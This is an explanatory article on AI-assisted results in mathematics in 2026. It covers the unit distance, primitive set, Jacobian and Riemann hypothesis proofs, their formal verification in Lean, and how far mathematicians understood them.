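*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of the proof. In it, nine outside mathematicians check and shorten the proof, and each adds comments. Several explain why nobody had found it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, points out that a mathematician would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős repeatedly said was true. They would also have had to believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and to know the relevant theory well enough to find the right ones.

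Will Sawin adds that the obvious first step is discouraging, because taking larger and larger grids in any one field of the right type gives Erdős's bound again, with no hint that the choice of field matters. The improvement appears only when the window stays fixed and the degree of the field grows. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using a varying family of fields, but kept their degree bounded. He had considered letting it grow, but found the idea "very scary" because it often fails and takes a long time to work through.

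Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying this one, if asked to look. She also criticizes the model's paper for not citing closely related earlier work. Number theorists had used the same towers of fields to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres, so the methods were familiar, though their use in the plane was new. Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious.

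Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the AI-generated counterexample for publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. He had at first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because he had expected a proof to need a major new idea but could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things. After seeing the solution, he guessed that a few fairly short hints would have led an expert to it.

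### From a few pages to 1.2 million lines

The nine published their version alongside OpenAI's announcement. According to Victor Wang, the complete argument takes a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. The model used many primes, but their version needs only one, raised to a high power, as Sawin suggested after reading the original. One example uses the prime 101 and fields built from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and gives an exponent of about $1 + 6 \times 10^{-38}$, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

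Within a week, others had adapted the idea to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. By the end of May, Bloom (2026) had explained in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* how number fields refute both Erdős's conjecture and the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. In June, Alpöge wrote a one-page disproof of a sharper form of the unit distance conjecture, which sets a limit of $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ for one constant $C$. The disproof doesn't reach a fixed power such as $n^{1.014}$, but it needs only fields made by adding square roots. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes how AI systems then formalized the disproof in one working day.

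Formalizing OpenAI's result took longer. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard recalls that the company Logical Intelligence sent a Lean version within a week, but it assumed the deep theorem from number theory. Its proof takes more than 100 pages and relies on class field theory, a large body of work from the early twentieth century. In 2025 Buzzard thought that formalizing this theory in full was a fantasy. On 26 June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version with no such assumptions. OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathlib then had 2.3 million lines, which people had written over nine years.

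The length of a Lean proof is thus a poor guide to whether people can follow the idea. Much of this proof establishes number theory that specialists already knew but Mathlib lacked, and that the human version can cite in a line.

### Sets in which no number divides another

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of its members divides another. The primes are primitive, and so are the numbers from 100 to 199. Erdős measured such a set by adding up $1/(a \log a)$ for each member $a$. The sum for the primes is about 1.637, and in 2022 Jared Duker Lichtman proved that no primitive set has a larger sum.

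The score falls if all the members are large. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the highest possible score approaches 1 as the members get larger. This is number 1196 on Bloom's list, which AlphaProof Nexus also drew on. Lichtman tried to prove this conjecture too, but could only prove that the limit is at most about 1.399.

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. He did not know the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper.

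Specialists had expected the conjecture to be true, but the model's method of proof surprised them. Terence Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Castelvecchi (2026) explains in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that they had started by restating the problem in terms of probability, whereas GPT kept the original language. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

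### A random walk through the divisors

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, give the clearest version of the idea, and they put it back into the language of probability. It relies on the von Mangoldt function $\Lambda$, a standard tool for studying primes. If $q$ is a power of a prime $p$, then $\Lambda(q) = \log p$, and otherwise $\Lambda(q) = 0$. Adding up its values over all divisors of $n$ gives exactly $\log n$:

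$$\sum_{q \mid n} \Lambda(q) = \log n.$$

For 12, the divisors that count are 2, 4 and 3. They contribute $\log 2$, $\log 2$ and $\log 3$, which add up to $\log 12$. Dividing each value by $\log 12$ gives the probabilities for a random walk. From 12, the walk moves to 6 (dividing by 2) with probability 0.28, to 3 (dividing by 4) with probability 0.28, or to 4 (dividing by 3) with probability 0.44. It continues in the same way until it reaches 1.

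The walk can also run upwards from 1, multiplying by a prime power at each step. With the right probabilities, it passes through a large number $n$ with probability very close to $1/(n \log n)$, which is what $n$ contributes to Erdős's score. Each number on the walk divides all the later ones, so the walk can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of passing through each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the members are all large, this sum is nearly the same as the score, so the score can't be much more than 1.

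Earlier work on primitive sets can be seen in hindsight as using a different walk, which always removes the largest prime factor and so goes from 12 to 4, then to 2, then to 1. Using the new walk, Alexeev and colleagues proved a second conjecture of Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, gave a short new proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes, and settled a corrected version of a conjecture that people had seen as unifying the subject. Their paper appeared about a month after Price's prompt. GPT helped with several of these proofs, but the eight authors wrote and checked the final versions.

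Lichtman called the original output "quite poor" and said that it took an expert to understand what the model was trying to say. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that he still judged the proof worthy of "The Book", in which Erdős imagined God keeping the most elegant proof of every theorem. Unlike AlphaProof's solution to Olympiad problem 6, the output already contained a good idea, but people had to extract it.

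### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map computes a point's new coordinates from its old ones by adding and multiplying. For example, the map $(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\ y)$ moves each point sideways, and another polynomial map, $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2,\ v)$, undoes it.

One can test whether a map is reversible near a point by computing its Jacobian determinant. This comes from the table of rates at which each new coordinate changes with each old one, and it measures how the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region. For the example above it is

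$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2y \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1.$$

If the determinant is not zero at some point, the map sends different points very close to that point to different places. Two points far apart could still be sent to the same place. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether this can happen when the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture is that it cannot, and that another polynomial map always undoes the first.

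On 19 July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had helped to find, after the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem. It is the map $F(x, y, z)$ with these three coordinates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\
F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}
$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it has no inverse. This can be checked by hand. At the second point, for instance, $F_3 = 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$. Buzzard told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that the result had been verified in Lean by the time he woke the next morning. On the same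 day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

Finding such a map is far harder than checking it. Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which he posted on his blog two days after the announcement. The polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have degree up to 18, and 1,329 coefficients must be zero for it to be constant. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust. A blind search would be very unlikely to succeed, and nothing in the formulas shows why the coefficients cancel.

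### Three ways to factor a polynomial

The explanation that Tao gives starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one:

$$(at + b)(ct^2 + dt + e) = ac\,t^3 + (ad+bc)\,t^2 + (ae+bd)\,t + be.$$

A typical cubic has three roots, and any one of them can belong to the linear factor. Apart from rescaling, there are therefore three ways to split the cubic into a linear and a quadratic factor, so the product alone doesn't determine the factors. But if the original factors are known and have no root in common, one can recover the new factors after a small change to the product, because the roots move only slightly and one can still tell which belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, and a counterexample must have both properties.

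Five numbers go in and four come out, however, while the conjecture is about maps between spaces of the same dimension. Tao imposes two conditions:

$$a^2e - abd + b^2c = 1, \qquad ad + bc = 1.$$

The left side of the first equation is zero exactly when the two factors share a root, so setting it to 1 ensures that they don't. It also fixes how the factors are scaled. The second equation sets the coefficient of $t^2$ in the product to 1, which leaves three coefficients as the output. The five inputs now have three degrees of freedom and lie on a curved surface. Tao shows that this surface is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, which is not true of every such surface. Any three numbers $a$, $y$ and $z$ give exactly one solution, with $b = 1 + ay$, $c = 1 - \tfrac32 ay + a^2z$ and similar formulas for $d$ and $e$.

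After trivial changes of variable, the result is Fable's map. Its three colliding points are simply three ways of writing the same product:

$$t^2 - \tfrac14 \;=\; 1 \cdot \left(t^2 - \tfrac14\right) \;=\; \left(t - \tfrac12\right)\left(t + \tfrac12\right) \;=\; \left(-t - \tfrac12\right)\left(-t + \tfrac12\right).$$

Here the coefficient of $t^3$ happens to be zero, and the linear factor is allowed to be the constant 1.

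Within two weeks of the announcement, others had extended the construction. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recounts that Gallagher found an infinite family of counterexamples the next day, and that three days later Speyer gave a geometric picture involving the tangent lines of a curve. Gao worked out new counterexamples in four and five dimensions with help from Fable. In September, van den Essen (2026), who had published a book on the conjecture in 2000, presented another method in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote.

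### Steps that are valid but unmotivated

A correct proof can still leave readers asking why anyone would take its steps. In *Beauty Is a Trap?*, Orzel reports a lecture in which the mathematician Nikhil Srivastava made this complaint about an AI solution to a research problem he had contributed to a test called First Proof. He and his students had found an elegant proof. The AI's proof was also correct, but it repelled him because it consisted of "Yes, you can do that, but why?" steps with no overall story. He found an AI solution to an Erdős problem more satisfying, and Orzel thinks that problem was the one about primitive sets.

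The complaint fits the Jacobian counterexample best, at least as Alpöge announced it. Mathew told Roytburg that one could check that it was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao told one in a post that same day, and only one important step in it still lacks a good reason. The second condition on the coefficients works because of the choice of three-dimensional slice, and most other slices do not give ordinary space. Tao can verify by calculation that this one does, but has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

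The primitive set proof had a similar gap, because the choice of the von Mangoldt function seemed unmotivated. Mathematicians discussed it under the problem's entry on Bloom's website, *Erdős Problem #1196*. One called the AI "lucky" to have found the approach that worked, since similar walks introduce awkward extra factors. Another explained why it worked. When the walk steps from $nq$ down to $n$, the probability depends on $q$ and on the size of $nq$, but not on how $n$ factors, so the chance of meeting $n$ can depend smoothly on its size. This is a good explanation of why the choice works, but it doesn't explain how GPT came to make it. The published summary of the model's reasoning doesn't mention the function.

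The unit distance proof fits the complaint least, since it generalizes Erdős's construction. The nine mathematicians found some unmotivated choices, such as a more awkward type of tower than the proof needed, but they could remove these detours.

All three results can therefore be understood by specialists, and are continuous with human mathematics. They also come from a selective sample. Wood points out that we can't tell from the unit distance result how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. And when Castelvecchi's article appeared in May 2026, AI systems could write proofs of at most three or four pages, so people were seeing only machine proofs short enough to study closely.

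## The Riemann hypothesis: a weaker result that experts unpacked, and a full proof too long to read

Machine proofs grew beyond three or four pages. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and then the hypothesis itself. Number theorists analyzed the first proof within weeks. The second appeared as 17 million lines of Lean with no paper, so mathematicians knew that it was correct before they knew how it worked.

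### Zeros and primes

The zeta function begins as a sum over the whole numbers, which equals a product over the primes:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}.$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives each $1/n^s$ exactly once, because every whole number factors into primes in only one way. The sum has a finite value only if $s$ is greater than 1, but in 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call its trivial zeros. All its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts are all 1/2. The first such zero is at about $\tfrac12 + 14.13i$.

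The zeros determine how irregular the primes are. An exact formula that goes back to Riemann uses the von Mangoldt function from the primitive set proof, where $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\sum_{n \le x} \Lambda(n) = x - \sum_{\rho} \frac{x^\rho}{\rho} - \log 2\pi - \tfrac12 \log\left(1 - x^{-2}\right).$$

The left side is about 94.0 for $x = 100$ and 996.7 for $x = 1{,}000$, so it stays close to $x$. The difference comes almost entirely from the sum over the nontrivial zeros $\rho$. A zero with real part $\beta$ contributes a wave whose height grows like $x^\beta$, so the zeros with the largest real parts contribute most as $x$ grows. If every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2, the error at $x = 10^{20}$ is at most about $10^{10}$, leaving aside slowly growing factors. If mathematicians know only that no real part exceeds 7/8, they can guarantee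 an error of at most about $3 \times 10^{17}$.

A few primes are also enough to approximate dozens of zeros closely. The survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) uses only the primes below 13 to approximate the first 50 zeros, with errors from about $10^{-55}$ to $10^{-3}$.

The zeta function has many relatives, called Dirichlet L-functions, whose terms are multiplied by a repeating sequence of weights. One example is $1 - 1/3^s + 1/5^s - 1/7^s + \cdots$. Its zeros control how evenly the odd primes split between those one more than a multiple of 4 and those one less. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of all these functions also have real part 1/2.

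### No zeros beyond 7/8

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that there is a number $B$ below 1 such that no zero has a real part greater than $B$. Earlier results excluded zeros only from a region that narrows towards the line with real part 1 as the imaginary part grows. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof with $B = 7/8$. The proof covers the zeta function and all Dirichlet L-functions, and it comes with a Lean version.

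The proof works with the Eisenstein integers, numbers of the form $a + b\omega$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $\omega$ is a complex cube root of 1. They factor into primes much as whole numbers do, and they suit questions about cubes. The main objects are cubic Gauss sums, which reflect how cubes are spread among the remainders on division by a given number. The cubic theta function combines these sums into one function with a useful symmetry. Liu (2026), in *Improved Zero-Free Half-Planes for the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, summarizes the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

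1. Form a certain average of the theta function's coefficients, depending on a scale $Z$ that can be as large as one likes.
2. Estimate the average using the function's symmetry. It is at most about $Z^{3/16}$.
3. Work out the same average using Poisson's formula, which also appears in the sphere packing proof. The main term now contains $1/L(s)$, where $L$ is a version of the zeta function for the Eisenstein integers. The reciprocal becomes infinite wherever $L$ is zero, and a zero with real part $\beta$ contributes about $Z^{\beta - 11/16}$.
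4. Compare the two answers. Since $\tfrac78 - \tfrac{11}{16} = \tfrac{3}{16}$, a zero with real part above 7/8 would make the average larger than step 2 allows.

Every nontrivial zero of the ordinary zeta function is also a zero of one of these versions, so the result carries over.

Most of the work concerns the other terms in step 3. They contain reciprocals of further L-functions, which might also have troublesome zeros. Such a zero would make two particular finite sums large at the same time, and the proof shows that this happens too rarely to spoil the comparison. Part of that argument requires knowing that no zero has a real part above 11/12, so the proof first establishes this weaker bound using a simpler average.

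The value 7/8 comes from a choice made in the proof. Liu gives the relation

$$B = \frac{11}{12} - \frac{\ell}{4},$$

where $\ell$ measures how large a role certain selected primes play in the average. With $\ell = 0$, this is the preliminary bound of 11/12. OpenAI's proof uses $\ell = 1/6$, the largest value for which one of the error terms vanishes, and that gives 7/8.

### What specialists recognized, and what they built

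According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one needed none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences already follow from this weaker result. Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the proof's techniques, so they were well placed to recognize them.

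The first improvement is dated 10 October, four days after the announcement. Liu raised $\ell$ slightly above 1/6, showed that the other error terms could absorb the change, and adjusted two more parameters. This lowered the bound only from 0.875 to about 0.874957. But Liu also proved that no choice of these parameters can lower it further without stronger underlying estimates, so others seeking a larger improvement know to look at those estimates.

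*A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026), to which Dean Cureton also contributed, appeared two days later. Every number field has its own zeta function, named after Richard Dedekind, and the paper excludes zeros with real part above $1 - 1/6000$ for all of them. It follows the strategy of another recent paper, on a conjecture of Emil Artin's, that obtained a weaker bound for certain fields. The hardest part was translating into Lean some work by David Kazhdan and Samuel Patterson on metaplectic forms, a family of functions that includes the cubic theta function.

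In November, Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, set out to make the argument shorter and easier to read. Ji replaced the Eisenstein integers with the Gaussian integers $a + bi$, and cubes with fourth powers. The Gaussian zeta function is a product of two functions:

$$\zeta_{\mathbb{Q}(i)}(s) = \zeta(s)\left(1 - \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{5^s} - \frac{1}{7^s} + \cdots\right).$$

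The second factor is never infinite, so if the product has no zeros in some region, neither does $\zeta(s)$. Ji's bound of 599/600 is much weaker than 7/8, but any bound below 1 proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Ji saved space by treating only this zeta function, choosing a series for which some awkward terms disappear, and citing a published limit on how many L-functions can have zeros far to the right. OpenAI's paper had to derive that limit.

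| Result | No zeros with real part above | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 0.875 | zeta and all Dirichlet L-functions |
| Liu, October 2026 | about 0.874957 | the same |
| Thorner, October 2026 | about 0.99983 | the zeta function of every number field |
| Ji, November 2026 | about 0.99833 | zeta and the L-function in the product above |

In earlier decades, such quick extensions would have been strong evidence that people understood the proof, but in 2026 they are weaker evidence. AI models helped Liu search for better bounds, and the AI system AxiomProver generated the proofs and Lean code in Thorner's paper. Hexagon, the site that hosts the paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Ji's simplification is better evidence because it shows what the argument doesn't need. It also supports Dunn's judgement, since the cubic setting could be replaced by another that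 number theorists had already studied.

### Certifying 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions. He had found it with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an archive of Lean source code. According to Torres's summary of Quanta's report, Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and guided it with his expertise, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore evidence of what a number theorist and an AI can do together, but it does not show how much of the strategy Claude would have found alone.

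The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after checking that it passed all four of Buzzard's tests. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Volunteers put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They worked from an exported file that contained no runnable code, so malicious code hidden in the original archive could not have interfered with them.

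Others repeated the checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a run at the University of Waterloo that compiled all 175,187 files and showed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on and found no errors.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also aimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft, but on the day it went online, people who examined it with AI models reported problems to Vakil. Any specialist with enough time could read Masullo's draft, but nobody could yet say whether it worked, whereas Alpöge's proof was known to work but was too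 long to read.

### The lines people still have to read

Someone still has to read the statement that these 17 million lines prove and judge whether it is the Riemann hypothesis. In Mathlib it looks like this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number $s$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. Without the condition about negative even integers, the statement would be false, because those are the trivial zeros and their real parts are not 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value at 1, and excluding 1 ensures that this value cannot affect whether the statement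 is true.

People wrote this definition before anyone had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added the zeta function, the Dirichlet L-functions and the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. Number theorists and Lean experts have since examined the statement closely.

The statements about Dirichlet L-functions need more care because they came with Alpöge's release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through all the theorem statements, a little over twenty lines in total, and examines what would happen if one left out each condition. Two of the statements about L-functions apply only to zeros with real part strictly greater than 0. It would be easy to write "at least 0" instead, and that would be wrong. For example, the L-function that keeps only the odd terms of the zeta function is

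$$1 + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{5^s} + \cdots = \left(1 - 2^{-s}\right)\zeta(s).$$

The factor $1 - 2^{-s}$ is zero at every integer multiple of $2\pi i/\log 2$, including $s = 0$. All these zeros have real part 0, so a statement that included them would be false.

A false statement would have been caught, because it has no valid proof. A statement that excluded too many zeros from its claim would be more dangerous, because it could be true and much easier to prove than the Riemann hypothesis, and every checker would accept the proof. Only a reader who knows what the hypothesis means can rule this out, but twenty lines are few enough for many people to check.

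### How the proof works

Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into a hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that turn this estimate into the Riemann hypothesis. The estimate concerns sums like

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y \log y + (1 + \gamma)\,y,$$

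where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. The last two terms subtract the expected size of the sum, so $G$ measures how far the primes depart from their usual density. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, $G(y)$ stays within about $0.046\sqrt{y}$ of $\log 2\pi \approx 1.838$. At $y = 10$, for instance, $G$ is about 1.861. The difference of 0.023 is well inside the permitted 0.146.

The proof bounds such sums only from above, and only by a slightly larger power of $y$ than $\sqrt{y}$, but this is enough to show that no zero has real part above 1/2. A zero with real part $\beta$ above 1/2 would make $G$ swing both up and down by amounts that grow like $y^\beta$, and the upward swings would eventually exceed the bound. Because many waves overlap, making this rigorous requires a standard tool, the Mellin transform. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none has real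 part below 1/2 either.

The estimate uses automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions that generalize modular forms. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) gives the clearest outline, following a later and shorter version of Alpöge's proof. The argument takes a space of automorphic forms whose dimension $D$ is very large and picks $n$ of its elements, where $n$ is nearly as large as $D$. These elements can be pictured as the edges of an $n$-dimensional box. The proof then estimates the size of the box in two ways.

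The upper estimate relies on theta lifts, which turn an automorphic form for one kind of symmetry into a form for another. The proof applies $m$ lifts in a chain, which bounds the lengths of the box's edges. Hadamard's inequality then bounds the volume, since a box with given edge lengths is largest when its edges are perpendicular. The relevant sum over primes, $\mathcal{R}$, appears in this bound multiplied by $m$ and with a minus sign, so a large value of $\mathcal{R}$ would force the box to be small.

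The lower estimate prevents the box from being too small. It generalizes the fact that a nonzero whole number is at least 1 away from 0. To use this, the proof has to control the denominators of the numbers involved and find a variant of the construction, called a twist, that satisfies several conditions at once. This step uses Galois representations, which describe the symmetries among the roots of polynomials with matrices. Wiles also used them to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Bounds in the style of Iwasawa theory, which dates from the 1950s, limit the size of certain groups built from these representations.

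Together, the two estimates give

$$D(A - 3L) \;\le\; n(A - m\mathcal{R} + L) + 2D I_0.$$

Here $A$ is a normalizing quantity that appears on both sides, and $L$ and $I_0$ are error terms. Rearranging gives

$$n\,m\,\mathcal{R} \;\le\; (n - D)(A + L) + 4DL + 2DI_0.$$

The first term on the right is never positive, because $n$ is at most $D$ and $A + L$ is not negative. The remaining terms are all error terms, so $m\mathcal{R}$ cannot be large. The chain has about $\sqrt{x}$ lifts, where $x$ is the size of the primes under study. Dividing by $m$ therefore limits $\mathcal{R}$ to roughly $1/\sqrt{x}$ times the errors, and this square root becomes the 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis.

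All these tools belong to human number theory. Tao said on the day of the release that the proof appeared to use "the full power of modern developments" in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a broad effort to connect number theory with automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta, thought it drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof combines these tools in a less familiar way. The February survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* proposed a strategy quite different from comparing the sizes of boxes, based on trace formulas and on approximating the zeta function with finitely many primes.

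### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge explained the lack of a paper by saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, a figure he has called a joke. Jay (2026) reported in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*) that only one of the code's 175,000 files contained any comments and that compiling the files took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

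Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the final theorem did not use. This would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument made up 6.6% of the whole. The rest built the tools it needed, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Much of the length was therefore background that a paper could have cited, as with the 1.2 million lines for the unit distance problem.

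On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two editions of a rewritten proof that he had produced with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer if Mathlib is already in place. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code, along with explanations and a navigation guide. Rubinstein checked that the compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original, and six kernels accepted it.

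The original proof's length was therefore a poor guide to how complicated the argument had to be. Even the readable edition is only about a fiftieth as long. The compact edition is also shorter than the pruned code for sphere packing in 24 dimensions, although the two are hard to compare because only the compact edition was written to be short. Claude helped to find a short argument within the Riemann hypothesis proof, whereas nobody has found one in the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. The number of lines is also a better measure of size than of readability, since a very compressed proof can be harder to follow than a longer one.

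### From code to a written argument

While Sernau was shortening the code, others were trying to explain it. Rubinstein had a 164-page guide ready on 21 November, the day after the release, and a 265-page version on 22 November. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, in the style of classical number theory, and limited it to the original Riemann hypothesis. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. It also works through the simplest case of the construction and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. A reader can follow the structure of the proof and see exactly which parts the guide takes from Lean.

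At the end of November, Liu published a written proof of about 700 pages. It follows Sernau's readable edition but cites only the mathematical literature, so in principle a reader doesn't need to consult the code. Jay had estimated that the compact edition corresponded to fewer than 1,300 pages, using Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for the original. Liu's paper is a better guide to the length because it is a written proof rather than an estimate.

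The paper also shows that the difficulty lies in the arithmetic needed for the lower estimate of the box, which takes more than 300 pages, with about 60 more in appendices. The final analytic step takes about seven. Naskręcki's atlas also separates these two parts. In addition to the check of the whole proof, it reports separate Lean checks that the analytic step works if one assumes the lower estimate.

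The certificate for Alpöge's code does not cover Liu's text. Bastounis and colleagues showed with the Navier–Stokes proof that a written argument can differ from its Lean counterpart, and the same could happen when someone turns code into prose. Liu used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help with drafting and reasoning, and thanks Kaiwen Jin for pointing out an error. Mathematicians still have to check whether these 700 pages prove the theorem, though the theorem itself is not in doubt.

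Other mathematicians were already presenting the proof in person. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it.

### How much people understood by early December

Tao had ranked the Riemann proof as the least digested of the three results of 20 November. He expected it to take some time to digest, but pointed out that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, thought distilling the ideas would take years.

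The ranking describes the first day, and experts' understanding improved quickly. By early December, number theorists could follow the whole analytic step because it uses classical methods. They could also explain the overall strategy, including why the estimate works in only one direction and where the 1/2 comes from, and they knew which established theories the proof relies on.

The lower estimate was much less well understood. Its ingredients are familiar to specialists, but the reasons they fit together are spread over hundreds of pages that had been available for only a few days. Nobody had yet found a short explanation like Tao's for the Jacobian counterexample, where factoring a polynomial explains nearly everything. So the proof of the Riemann hypothesis builds on human mathematics throughout, but at that point mathematicians could readily follow only part of it.

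The method has already spread to other problems. On 29 November, Liu and the company Axiom independently released proofs of the corresponding hypothesis for the zeta functions of two large classes of number fields. Both proofs compare determinants built from theta lifts, as the original does, but they reach the full result differently. Liu proves the result for a larger number field and then deduces it for the original one. Axiom starts with one of the two classes and derives the other from it. Within nine days of a release that nobody could read, the argument had been explained well enough to be adapted in two ways, although AI systems may have done much of the adapting.

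## Experiments on whether machines have their own way of doing mathematics

Most judgements so far about whether a machine's proof is like a person's come from experts looking at one proof at a time. A better test would give people and machines the same theorems and tools. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, came close by asking three language models to reprove all of Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek geometry textbook from around 300 BC.

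### Euclid's theorems, proved again

Euclid starts from 5 postulates, 5 common notions (for example, things equal to the same thing are equal to each other) and 132 definitions. The 465 propositions follow in order, and each proof may use only what comes before it. Thomas Heath's English translation lists the earlier items each proof cites, so one can compare a machine's choices with Euclid's.

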